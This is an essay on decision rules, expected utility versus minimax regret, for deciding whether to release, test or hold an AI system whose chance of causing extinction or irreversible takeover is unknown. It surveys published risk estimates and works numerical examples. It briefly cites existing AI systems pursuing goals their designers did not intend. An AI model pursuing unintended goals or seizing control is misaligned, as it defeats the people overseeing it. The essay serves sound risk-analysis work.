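# Minimax Regret and Expected Utility in AI Deployment Decisions When the Probability of Catastrophe Is Unknown

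## The decision: release, test or hold an AI system without an agreed probability of disaster

Expected utility and minimax regret are two rules for choosing between options whose results depend on facts the decision maker does not know. Under expected utility, the decision maker assigns a probability to each way the facts might be, averages each option's value using those probabilities, and chooses the option with the highest average. Under minimax regret, which needs no probabilities, the decision maker works out how far each option could fall short of the best choice in hindsight, and chooses the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.

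Both rules apply when AI companies and governments decide whether to release a powerful AI system that might cause an irreversible disaster, such as human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. Published estimates of the probability of such a disaster range from well under 1 percent to 50 percent or more. If everyone accepted a single probability, averaging losses and averaging regrets would always rank the options in the same order, so the choice between them would not matter. The decision is harder when nobody can defend a single probability and the worst outcome cannot be undone.

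### Policies, states and regret

A *policy* is an option open to the decision maker, such as releasing a system now, testing it first, or holding it back. A *state* is a full description of the unknown facts that do not depend on the policy, such as whether the system is dangerous. *Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is, and *loss* is that number with its sign reversed. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) lay out the standard framework in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. It has a set C of policies, a set S of states, and one true state s* that the decision maker does not know. The utility of policy c in state s is u(c, s). A decision maker who knew s* would pick the policy with the highest u(c, s*).

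*Regret* is the distance from that ideal. For policy c in state s,

regret(c, s) = [highest u(d, s) among all policies d in C] − u(c, s).

In a given state, regret is zero for the best policy and positive for any policy that does worse. The term does not refer to an emotion.

The two states cannot be "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", because states must not depend on the policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it and whether they will hold it back. He objects to treating AI development as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. The framework can represent his view by including the danger in the state and the precautions in the policy, so that certain combinations of the two lead to catastrophe.

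One policy weakly dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Dominitz and Manski report near-consensus that nobody should choose a weakly dominated policy, but there is no such agreement on how to choose among the rest. The best remaining policy depends on the state, so a decision maker needs a further principle, and there are several reasonable ones.

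The usual further principle starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution over the states that the decision maker holds before more evidence arrives. Whether a decision maker always has one is an old question. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the odds are known, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where people can list what might happen but cannot attach probabilities to the outcomes. Much recent writing uses the term *deep uncertainty*. The legal scholar Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, applies it where analysts cannot quantify probabilities with reasonable confidence, and gives runaway AI and climate tipping points as examples of events too unprecedented for that. Here it means that no single prior can be defended or agreed on. This is a weaker condition than total ignorance, because people may still be able to rule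 some priors out.

### How far apart the estimates lie

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Respondents were asked to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform human workers at every task, will exist at some point, and to divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer for the worst outcome was 5 percent and the mean was 9 percent. Even among the 68 percent of respondents who found good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half gave the worst outcome at least 5 percent.

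Grace and colleagues also gave each respondent one of three questions about extinction. One version asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another asked only about such disasters caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI systems. Every disaster that fits the narrower wording also fits the broader one, so coherent answers to the narrower question should be no higher. But 51 percent of those who got the narrower question put the chance above 10 percent, against 47 percent for the broader one. Different people answered the two versions, and a gap of that size could be due to chance, but it suggests that respondents were reporting a general level of worry more than calculating a probability.

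Professional forecasters gave much lower estimates. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 88 "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records on shorter-range questions) and 74 subject experts. The participants estimated the chance that AI will drive humanity extinct by 2100 and spent months trying to change one another's minds.

Estimates from people who work on AI risk are at the high end. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Irving (2026) puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a higher number in *How to pace the US frontier*, a proposal for American regulation. In it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) consider the period between an AI that fully automates coding and an AI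 that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. They suppose that at full speed this period lasts a year and a half and carries a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover, and that strict risk assessment by outsiders would lower the chance to around 40 percent. They offer these numbers "for the sake of example" and call themselves highly uncertain, a qualification that is easily lost when others repeat the 75 percent. The economist Gan (2026), who builds a model on the 75 percent figure in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, keeps the qualification and also cites lower figures, including 25 percent from the group Samotsvety Forecasting.

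| Whose figure | What they estimated | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | median 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | the same event | median 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | "extremely bad" long-run outcome, given high-level machine intelligence | median 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | medians 5% or 10%, by wording |
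| Samotsvety Forecasting, 2022 | takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 | 25% |
| Lifland and colleagues, 2026 | irreversible takeover, with risk assessment in force | about 40%, as an example |
| Irving, 2026 | everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | about 50% |
| Lifland and colleagues, 2026 | irreversible takeover at full speed | 75%, as an example |

The rows do not all concern the same event. A takeover need not kill anyone, some questions have a deadline and others don't, and the 75 percent is conditional on a particular way of developing AI. The tournament and the survey also predate the systems of 2025 and 2026. These differences explain part of the spread, but much of it is disagreement. Everyone in the tournament answered the same question, and a quarter of its AI experts answered 12 percent or more, about thirty times the superforecasters' median.

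Scenarios describe possible outcomes in detail without giving their probabilities. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) narrate the arrival of superhuman AI as their best guess about the near future. They give the story two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown", but don't state how likely each is. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, by several of the same writers, summarises the earlier forecast as either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

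### Why evidence has not narrowed the range

An insurer estimates a driver's chance of crashing from the records of past drivers of the same age in the same city. There are no past cases of human extinction through AI, and the substitutes people have tried, such as the extinction of animal species or the upheaval of the industrial revolution, resemble it only loosely. There is also no physical theory to replace the missing record, as there is for asteroids, where astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones.

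More data of the kind already available would not help much. Dominitz and Manski describe what econometricians call identification problems, which do not shrink as the sample grows. Their examples are surveys that many people decline to answer and medical trials, where nobody can observe what the other treatment would have done for the same patient. Surveying twice as many people would not reveal how those who decline would have answered. The record of AI releases has the same defect because it covers only systems that were too weak to take over anything. A thousand more uneventful releases of such systems would add evidence only about systems that weak. To apply the record to a much stronger system, an analyst has to assume that it behaves like the weaker ones. Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" applies here: stronger assumptions give more precise conclusions, but fewer people have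 reason to believe them.

With frontier AI, the list of possible disasters is itself incomplete. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, compare AI with new medicines. A regulator who worries that a drug may damage the liver, by contrast, already knows what liver damage looks like and how serious it is, and is unsure only how often it will occur. Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have imagined but not yet seen, and those they have not imagined. They warn against the habit of inferring future dangers only from past ones. An incomplete list of outcomes goes beyond Knight's uncertainty, in which the possible outcomes are known.

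Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters price them. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one official exercise, they estimate their losses from a car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium at a named street corner in Atlanta. The method can lower estimates as well as raise them, since a vaguely imagined disaster sometimes looks less likely once someone spells out each step. Carpenter and colleagues do not expect it to remove the ambiguity, though, and every rule in decision theory has the same limitation. The decision maker has to write down the set S of states in advance, and a state missing from S has no effect on the answer.

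Finally, the estimates depend on systems that do not exist yet and on safety methods that nobody has tried on them. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, writes that no one currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, yet any estimate of the benefit of a delay depends on that quantity. Researchers would ordinarily settle such questions by trying the system and counting the failures, but they cannot do this when the first failure is permanent.

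### Whether the numbers may guide policy

Some critics conclude that governments should ignore estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by citing past cases, a reliable theory or a record of good forecasts. There are no past cases of AI catastrophe and no reliable theory of it, and much of the essay explains why a forecaster's record cannot help with rare events.

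They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about, except that one never gives a probability below 1 percent and so overstates all the rarest dangers. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They calculate that the better forecaster would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95 percent chance of the better logarithmic score, which rewards the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. On the Brier score, which penalises squared error, it would take about a trillion. The numbers are so large because the two forecasters differ on only 1 percent of events, and on those the better one gains only about 0.01 in average logarithmic score. That makes the overall advantage roughly 0.01 × 0.01, or one ten-thousandth per forecast, which is easily hidden by chance variation in the scores.

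These figures assume that the forecasters answer different questions. If both answer the same ones, the effects of luck on the other 99 percent cancel exactly, and roughly a hundred thousand questions would be enough on either score. That is far fewer, but still more resolved questions than any forecaster has answered.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because AI research attracts people who believe AI will transform the world and forecasting attracts people who worry about extinction. They set aside reasons the estimates might be too low because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict what others may do. They argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

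In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Tokson (2024) replies that this principle would rule out many existing laws. Governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact probabilities, and Tokson sees no reason to hold AI regulation to a stricter standard. He favours choosing the policy with the best worst case. He also argues that the estimates have a basis, because a forecaster can break extinction through AI into components, estimate the probability of each and multiply them. Each component has some history: machines have overtaken people in one domain after another, existing AI systems have pursued goals that their designers did not intend, and humans have driven many less capable species extinct.

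Multiplying the component probabilities lets others dispute the reasoning one step at a time, but it does not make the result precise. If there are three components and reasonable people could put each anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8, the product could be anywhere between 0.8 percent and 51 percent, which is not far from the disagreement we started with. Tokson also relies on the claim that a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or its equivalent at 10 percent or more. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, only one of the three extinction questions produced such a majority, and it was narrow.

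The case against using the numbers also has a weak point. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI development are likely to *increase* existential risk. As a reader objected beneath the essay, that is also a forecast about an unprecedented event, so their doubts about other people's forecasts apply to it. The AI Futures Project's *AI as profoundly abnormal technology* disputes their wider outlook, especially their view that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict speed limits hold back its progress, but that disagreement is more about AI than about probability.

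The camps disagree less about what to do than their tone suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that are compatible with a range of possible estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader asked in a comment why such policies should not also have to do good if the risk is high. Together, these two demands are very similar to a regret test, since a low-regret policy does not fall far short of the best choice whichever end of the range turns out to be right. So even someone who refuses to put a number on the probability of catastrophe needs a decision rule that works without one.

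### A release decision in numbers

The following small example uses invented numbers to compare the rules. A company has built a powerful AI system that is either safe or dangerous, and it can choose one of three policies: *release now*, *test first* or *hold*. Utilities are relative to holding, so *hold* scores 0 in both states.

| Utility | System is safe | System is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 100 | −1000 |
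| Test first | 80 | −60 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 |

Releasing a safe system at once has a utility of 100, and releasing a dangerous one causes a disaster with a utility of −1000. Testing takes a year, and if the system is safe, that delay loses 20 in benefits and leaves 80. The test passes every safe system and catches 94 percent of dangerous ones. The company holds back the dangerous systems that are caught, for a utility of 0, and releases the 6 percent that the test misses. The utility of testing a dangerous system is therefore an average, 0.94 × 0 + 0.06 × (−1000) = −60. The 6 percent is a risk in Knight's sense because its odds are known, so the deep uncertainty concerns only whether the system is dangerous.

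A policy's regret in each column is the best entry in that column minus the policy's own entry. The best entry is 100 (release now) if the system is safe and 0 (hold) if it is dangerous.

| Regret | System is safe | System is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 100 − 100 = 0 | 0 − (−1000) = 1000 |
| Test first | 100 − 80 = 20 | 0 − (−60) = 60 |
| Hold | 100 − 0 = 100 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

The hold policy shows how regret differs from loss. Its loss is 0 whether the system is safe or dangerous, but its regret is 100 if the system is safe, because the company gives up everything a safe release would have brought. No policy dominates another. Test first is not the best policy in either state, but it does better than release now if the system is dangerous and better than hold if the system is safe.

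Let p be the probability that the system is dangerous. The probability of disaster is then p under release now, 0.06p under test first and zero under hold, so one can infer little about p from an estimate of catastrophe without knowing which policy the estimator assumed. The published estimates also concern the future of humanity rather than a single product. Still, substituting three of them for p gives a rough check on how much the disagreement matters. At 0.38 percent, release now has the highest expected utility, 95.8 against 79.5 for test first. At 10 percent, test first leads with 66, while release now falls to −10. At 75 percent, test first is worth −25, and the company does best to hold.

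## Why expected loss and expected regret agree when the probabilities are known

In the release example, expected utility favored a different policy at each of the three probabilities, 0.38, 10 and 75 percent. A company that minimized expected regret instead would have chosen the same policy as expected utility at each one. With a single prior, the two methods rank any list of policies in the same order, as three lines of algebra show. This result depends on how the decision maker draws up the table, though, and it fails for one very natural way of setting out a decision about AI catastrophe.

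### The proof

Write P(s) for the probability of state s, and best(s) for the highest utility that any available policy has in that state, so that regret is best(s) − u(c, s). The expected regret of policy c is the average of its regrets, weighted by the probabilities (Σ means "add up over all the states"):

expected regret of c = Σ P(s) × [best(s) − u(c, s)]

= Σ P(s) × best(s) − Σ P(s) × u(c, s)

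= B − expected utility of c.

B is the *benchmark term*, the expected utility of someone who learns the state before choosing. It is the same for every policy because it does not contain c. If one policy has 10 more expected utility than another, it therefore has 10 less expected regret. Ranking policies by expected utility, expected regret or expected loss gives the same order. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, state the result in terms of expected loss, for planners who want to keep costs down.

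Any number that depends only on the state cancels in the same way as best(s), so a planner could measure shortfalls from the average or median option and still get the expected-utility ranking. Anderson and Zachary give the example of a planner who must decide how much power generation Britain needs without knowing whether homes will switch to hydrogen heating. The hydrogen network would be expensive, but it would cost the same whatever the planner builds, so it raises every option's expected cost equally and doesn't affect the regrets.

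Denœux (2019), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, derives the same three lines as a special case of a broader rule. This rule allows weights on groups of states, because some evidence points to a group without singling out one state in it. It takes a policy's worst regret within each group and then averages over the groups. If all the weight is on one group that contains every state, the result is minimax regret. If all the weight is on single states, the weights are ordinary probabilities and the result is expected utility. These are the two extremes of the formula, and which one applies depends on how finely the evidence separates the states.

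B does vary with the prior. In the release example, it is 95 when the chance of danger is 5 percent and 25 when the chance is 75 percent. This doesn't matter to someone with one prior, but Lim and Park (2026) point out in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* that B no longer cancels for someone with several.

### The release decision at 5 percent

Suppose the company accepts a 5 percent chance that its system is dangerous.

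| Policy | Expected utility | Expected regret | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × (−1000) = 45 | 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1000 = 50 | 95 |
| Test first | 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × (−60) = 73 | 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 60 = 22 | 95 |
| Hold | 0 | 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 0 = 95 | 95 |

A company that knew in advance whether the system was safe would release a safe one for 100 and hold a dangerous one for 0. The system is safe with probability 0.95, so the benchmark term is 0.95 × 100 = 95. Expected payoff and expected regret add up to 95 in every row, so the option with the highest expected payoff, testing first, also has the lowest expected regret.

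If the probability of danger is p, the expected utilities are 100 − 1100p for release now, 80 − 140p for test first and 0 for hold. The expected regrets are 1000p, 20 + 40p and 100 − 100p. Under either set of formulas, release now and test first tie when 960p = 20, and test first and hold tie when 140p = 80. The company should therefore release now if p is below 1/48 (about 2.1 percent), test first if p is between 1/48 and 4/7 (about 57 percent), and hold if p is above 4/7. Two executives who put p at 5 and 50 percent should both choose to test first.

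The agreement also holds after new evidence arrives, as Lim and Park note, because the decision maker repeats the same algebra with updated probabilities. Suppose the company runs the test and the system passes, which lowers the chance that it is dangerous from 5 percent to about 0.3 percent. Releasing the system then has an expected utility of about 77 and an expected regret of about 3. Holding it has an expected utility of 0 and an expected regret of about 80, so release is better on both measures.

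### What further evaluation is worth

The lowest expected regret in the table, 22, equals the benchmark term minus the highest expected utility (95 − 73). It is also what the company would gain on average by learning for certain whether the system is dangerous before it chooses. Decision analysts call this the *expected value of perfect information*. The idea goes back at least to a 1961 book by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer, which Aldridge (2026) cites in *Regret Equals Integrated Covariance*. Aldridge, like many writers on machine learning, uses "regret" for this one number, but in the table every policy has an expected regret, and only the smallest is the value of perfect information.

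*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) explains the value of information by how it would change the decision. When the probability of danger is 5 percent, the company plans to test. If it learned that the system was safe, it would release at once and gain 20. If it learned that the system was dangerous, it would hold and avoid an expected loss of 60. The average gain from the information is 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 60 = 22. If the same policy were best in both states, the information would be worth nothing, however large the stakes.

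No study can reveal more than the truth, so any further study before the company chooses is worth at most 22. A study that costs more than that, counting any delay it causes, is not worth commissioning. A cheaper study may not be worth it either, because its results may be wrong or inconclusive. For imperfect studies, Jackson and colleagues define the *expected value of sample information* as the gain in expected utility from acting on a study's results, before subtracting its cost.

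If release now and hold were the only options, the company would release at a prior of 5 percent, for an expected utility of 45. Perfect information would raise this by 50, to 95. The company's own test would raise it by 47, to 92, if the results arrived instantly. The year's delay reduces that gain by 19, to 28, which gives the 73 in the table. This is 22 less than with perfect information, of which 19 comes from the delay and 3 from dangerous systems that the test misses. At this prior, a flawless test that also took a year would add at most 3, while a faster test of the same quality could add up to 19.

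The cap changes with p. It is 3.8 at 0.38 percent, rises to about 43 at the 57 percent threshold, where the company is indifferent between testing and holding, and falls to 25 at 75 percent. Someone with a range of priors has a range of caps, and the highest cap need not be at either end of the range of priors, as *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) shows. The cap is measured in utility, and in general it differs from the most a buyer would pay for the information, according to *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013), though the two are equal if utility is linear in money.

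### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that both sums are finite. If a disaster counts as an infinite loss, releasing now and testing first both have an expected utility of minus infinity at any p above zero, so neither expected loss nor expected regret shows which is better.

The agreement also assumes a fixed list of policies, because best(s) depends on which policies are available. Adding a policy that does better than all the existing ones in some state raises each existing policy's expected regret by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. However, regrets calculated from different lists are not comparable.

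Finally, it assumes that each state has the same probability under every policy. Otherwise, the benchmark term differs between policies and does not cancel. *Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet* (2023) explains that the term "states of nature" reflects this requirement. In practice, the requirement is easy to violate. Anderson and Zachary warn that some planning decisions make the future that suits them more likely. With AI, the tempting mistake is to treat the catastrophe itself as a state, even though its probability can depend on the policy chosen.

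### Why "doom" should not be a column

Suppose policy A has a utility of 100 if no catastrophe happens and −150 if one does, and the chance of catastrophe under A is 50 percent. Holding has a utility of 0 and never leads to catastrophe.

| | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of A | 100 | −150 |
| Utility of holding | 0 | 0 |
| Regret of A | 0 | 150 |
| Regret of holding | 100 | 0 |
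| Probability under A | 50% | 50% |
| Probability under holding | 100% | 0% |

The expected utility of A is −25 and that of holding is 0, so holding is better. But the expected regret of A is 75 and that of holding is 100, which makes A look better.

The benchmark terms, which are 50 for A and 100 for holding, cause the problem. Holding makes "no catastrophe" certain, and A gains 100 in that column. The analyst therefore compares holding with a world in which A is sure to succeed, although A succeeds only half the time. In a table like this, the better a policy is at preventing catastrophe, the more regret it incurs for the benefits it gave up.

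Relabeling the columns "the system is safe" and "the system is dangerous" fixes the problem. Each has a probability of 50 percent under either policy. The utilities and regrets stay the same, and only the last row of the table changes. The expected regret of holding falls to 50, compared with 75 for A, so the two measures agree again.

Another weakness of the bad table is that it assigns 0 to holding under "catastrophe", a combination that cannot happen. An analyst might reasonably leave that cell blank. Then −150 would be the best utility in the column, and A would have no regret in either column, so its expected regret would be zero.

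Philosophers know the underlying mistake from the case of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, he reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass and also if he is going to fail, so he may as well not study. The corresponding argument about AI would be that precautions are useless if catastrophe is coming and unnecessary if it isn't. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* attaches numbers to the student's problem:

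| | Pass | Fail | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 | 90% |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 | 20% |

With these figures, studying has the higher expected utility (0.1 versus −0.6). But not studying has the better entry in both columns, so its expected regret is zero, while studying has an expected regret of 4.2.

Expected utility works with columns like these if each row uses its own probabilities, as in the textbook's calculation. Such calculations are routine in economics, where *Utility Maximization Under Endogenous Uncertainty* (2025) observes that the action often affects the probabilities. An analyst who adds regrets to such a table can therefore start from correct expected utilities and still get the wrong answer.

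The philosophers Brian Skyrms and David Lewis developed versions of decision theory that avoid the problem. In these versions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them, the states contain only facts that the decision maker cannot influence. In Skyrms's version, the value in each cell is an average over everything else. The −60 for testing a dangerous system is an average of this kind.

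One theory deliberately combines regret-like comparisons with policy-dependent probabilities. Wedgwood (2011), in *Gandalf's solution to the Newcomb problem*, compares the options within each state but weights the states by their probabilities given the option chosen. He presents this as an alternative to the standard versions of expected utility. It does not justify a doom column, however. As *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* explains, the theory's states still lie outside the agent's causal control, so the choice can only be evidence about them. For instance, a company's willingness to skip testing might be a sign that it had also trained the system carelessly.

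How much a doom column distorts the result depends on the numbers. If the company in the release example used "disaster" and "no disaster" as its columns and entered 0 for holding in both, the expected-regret thresholds would move only from 2.1 to 2.3 percent and from 57 to 60 percent. If it left the impossible cell blank, release now would have an expected regret of zero at every value of p, even if the system were certain to be dangerous.

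Mistaking a forecast of disaster for a value of p can do just as much harm. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of disaster at 4 percent. If the forecast assumes an immediate release, p is 4 percent and the company should test. If it assumes testing first, p is 0.04 ÷ 0.06, or about 67 percent, and the company should hold.

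## When only a range of probabilities can be defended

Two executives who put the probability of danger at 5 percent and 50 percent could still agree to test first. But suppose one says 1 percent, which favours releasing now, and the other says 75 percent, which favours holding. If neither can show the other to be wrong, the company still can't act on both estimates.

The company could treat both numbers and everything between them as possible, and judge each policy by its worst result over that range. "Worst" can mean the lowest expected utility or the highest expected regret, and the choice now affects the decision. With a range of 1 to 75 percent, the company holds the system if it uses expected utility and tests it if it uses expected regret.

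### Two worst-case rules

The usual argument for working with a set of priors comes from a thought experiment Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) describes it with two urns, each containing 100 balls that are either black or red. Urn A has 50 of each colour, while the proportions in urn B are unknown. A bet on a colour pays $100 if a ball of that colour is drawn. People tend not to care which colour they bet on, but they prefer betting on urn A to betting on urn B. No probability fits those preferences. Someone who prefers to bet on black from A rather than black from B must think that black has a chance below one half in B. The same reasoning applies to red, but the two chances must add up to 1.

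Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that people know too little about urn B to form a prior. They consider a set of priors and value each bet at its lowest expected utility over that set. This is *worst-case expected utility*:

worst-case expected utility of c = min_P Σ P(s) × u(c, s),

where min_P means the lowest value over all the priors P in the set. The decision maker picks the policy for which this number is highest. The paper, which a journal published in 1989, also gives axioms under which a person's choices must follow this rule.

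Hayashi (2008), in *Regret aversion and opportunity dependence*, gives axioms for the corresponding rule about regret, as the economist Joerg Stoye has also done. It picks the policy with the lowest *worst-case expected regret*:

worst-case expected regret of c = max_P Σ P(s) × [best(s) − u(c, s)].

If the set contains one prior, both rules reduce to maximizing expected utility. If it contains every possible prior, the worst prior for a policy puts all its weight on that policy's worst state, and the rules become maximin and minimax regret. Most real decisions fall between these extremes.

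In the release example, each policy's expected utility and expected regret change linearly with p, so each policy does worst at one end of the range. The company therefore only has to check p at 1 percent and 75 percent.

| Policy | Expected utility at 1% | Expected utility at 75% | Worst | Expected regret at 1% | Expected regret at 75% | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 89 | −725 | −725 | 10 | 750 | 750 |
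| Test first | 78.6 | −25 | −25 | 20.4 | 50 | 50 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99 | 25 | 99 |

Hold has the best worst-case expected utility, and test first has the lowest worst-case expected regret.

### Why the benchmark term stops cancelling

Under any single prior, expected regret is still the benchmark term B minus expected utility. With a set of priors, the formula becomes

worst-case expected regret of c = max_P [B(P) − expected utility of c under P].

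Lim and Park point out that B varies with the prior. Here it falls from 99 at a prior of 1 percent to 25 at 75 percent. If B were the same for every prior, it could be moved outside the bracket, and the two rules would rank the policies identically.

Hold shows the effect most clearly. Its expected utility is 0 under every prior, but its expected regret equals B, which is largest when the system is almost certainly safe. Test first does worst on both measures when the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent, and at that prior hold is better by 25 on both. The regret rule instead compares test first at 75 percent with hold at 1 percent, because those are the priors at which each policy's expected regret is highest.

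A change to the example shows how much depends on B. Suppose the company has an insurance contract that pays 100 if the system proves dangerous, whatever the company decides. Like the cost of the hydrogen network, the payment leaves every regret unchanged and would not affect the choice under a single prior. But the best available utility is now 100 in both states, so B is 100 under every prior. The worst expected utilities become −650 for release now, 50 for test first and 1 for hold, and the rule that recommended holding now recommends testing. It is odd that a payment the company cannot influence should decide whether it runs a test, although someone who fears the dangerous state may reasonably be less cautious once it is insured.

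Worst-case expected utility and worst-case expected regret can favor different options even when no catastrophe is possible. Halpern and Leung (2018), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, imagine a robot that falls downstairs while delivering a thousand cupcakes. Depending on the height of the stairs, it has broken either one cupcake, which the client will tolerate, or ten, which is too many. Carrying on has a utility of 10,000 if one is broken and −10,000 if ten are, while going back for new cupcakes has a utility of 0. Opening the box to check first reduces utility by 4,999, which leaves 5,001 if one is broken and −4,999 if ten are. If the robot cannot rule out either height, going back has the best worst-case expected utility, but checking has the lowest worst-case expected regret, at 4,999 against 10,000 for each of the others. Like testing the AI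 system, checking is neither the best nor the worst choice in hindsight.

Hayashi defends attention to regret in a companion paper, *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty* (2008). The paper objects that maximin turns down a huge possible gain to avoid a tiny possible loss, and so often amounts to advice to do nothing. Using a set of priors makes this problem less severe, since a policy's benefits still count under its worst prior. But in the release example, the 78.6 that testing offers at a probability of 1 percent would not affect testing's worst-case expected utility even if it were ten times larger.

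### When the rules must agree

The two rules must agree when the set contains a single prior, and also when B is constant across the set. Ellsberg's urns are an example of the second case. Whichever ball is drawn, some available bet would have won, so the best result is $100 in every state. If we count utility in dollars, each bet's worst-case expected regret is 100 minus its worst-case expected utility, so urn A is the better choice under both rules. The urns are evidence against a single prior, but because the rules agree here, they cannot show which one people follow.

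A policy that is best under every prior in the set satisfies both rules. It does at least as well as each rival at every prior, so its worst value is at least as good as theirs. "Test first" has the highest expected utility when the probability of catastrophe is between 2.1 and 57 percent, so a company with a range of 5 to 50 percent can choose it under either rule.

The two rules can agree even when none of these conditions holds. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is between 1 and 10 percent. Releasing now has the highest expected utility at 1 percent, and testing first has the highest at 10 percent. Across the range, the worst expected utility is −10 for releasing now, 66 for testing first and 0 for holding. The worst expected regret is 100 for releasing now, 24 for testing first and 99 for holding. Both rules select testing first because its worst expected utility is the highest and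 its worst expected regret is the lowest.

In this example, the rules lead to different policies only if the range extends above 57 percent. A higher chance of danger never improves the expected utility of any of the three policies, so worst-case expected utility depends only on the upper end of the range. A company using that rule chooses the policy with the highest expected utility at the upper end, so in effect whoever gives the highest estimate that nobody can refute makes the decision. The company tests if the highest probability it can't rule out is 50 percent, and holds if it is 60 percent.

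Worst-case expected regret depends on both ends of the range. If the range runs from L to H, the rule recommends holding only when 100L + 40H is greater than 80. If the upper end is 75 percent, the lower end must be above 50 percent. If the lower end is below 40 percent, the rule never recommends holding, even if the upper end is 100 percent. So an optimist whose low estimate nobody can refute can prevent a hold under this rule, just as a pessimist can force one under the other rule.

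The result also depends on how regret is defined. *Regret-Based Budgeted Decision Rules under Severe Uncertainty* (Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes, 2024) compares each policy with the one that has the highest expected utility under the same prior. That is the choice of someone who knows the correct odds, whereas B describes someone who knows whether the system is dangerous. For probabilities from 1 to 75 percent, testing first is still best on this measure, with a largest shortfall of 25, against 89 for holding and 725 for releasing now. For probabilities from 45 to 75 percent, worst-case expected regret is lower for testing (50) than for holding (55), but the largest shortfall is lower for holding (17) than for testing (25).

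Nakharutai and colleagues also describe a more cautious rule, which removes a policy only if a single other policy has a higher expected utility under every prior. If the probability ranges from 1 to 10 percent, this rule removes the hold policy, because the test-first policy has a higher expected utility throughout that range. If it ranges from 1 to 75 percent, the rule removes nothing.

### Averaging the priors into one

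Expected utility is still the prevailing theory of rational choice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), which lists imprecise probabilities among four major challenges to it. A Bayesian, who represents all uncertainty by probabilities, may answer that a range is just an unfinished estimate. Someone unsure about p can assign a probability to each of its possible values, then average the values, weighted by those probabilities, to get the overall chance that the system is dangerous. If only this overall chance should matter to the decision, the company has a single prior again and the two rules agree.

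Suppose it spreads its uncertainty evenly from 1 to 75 percent. The average is 38 percent.

| Policy | Expected utility at 38% | Expected regret at 38% |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | −318 | 380 |
| Test first | 26.8 | 35.2 |
| Hold | 0 | 62 |

Testing is best on both measures.

A policy's expected utility is linear in p, so its average over the range equals its value at the average p. People disagree about whether the company can supply the weights for that average and whether the spread around it should affect the decision.

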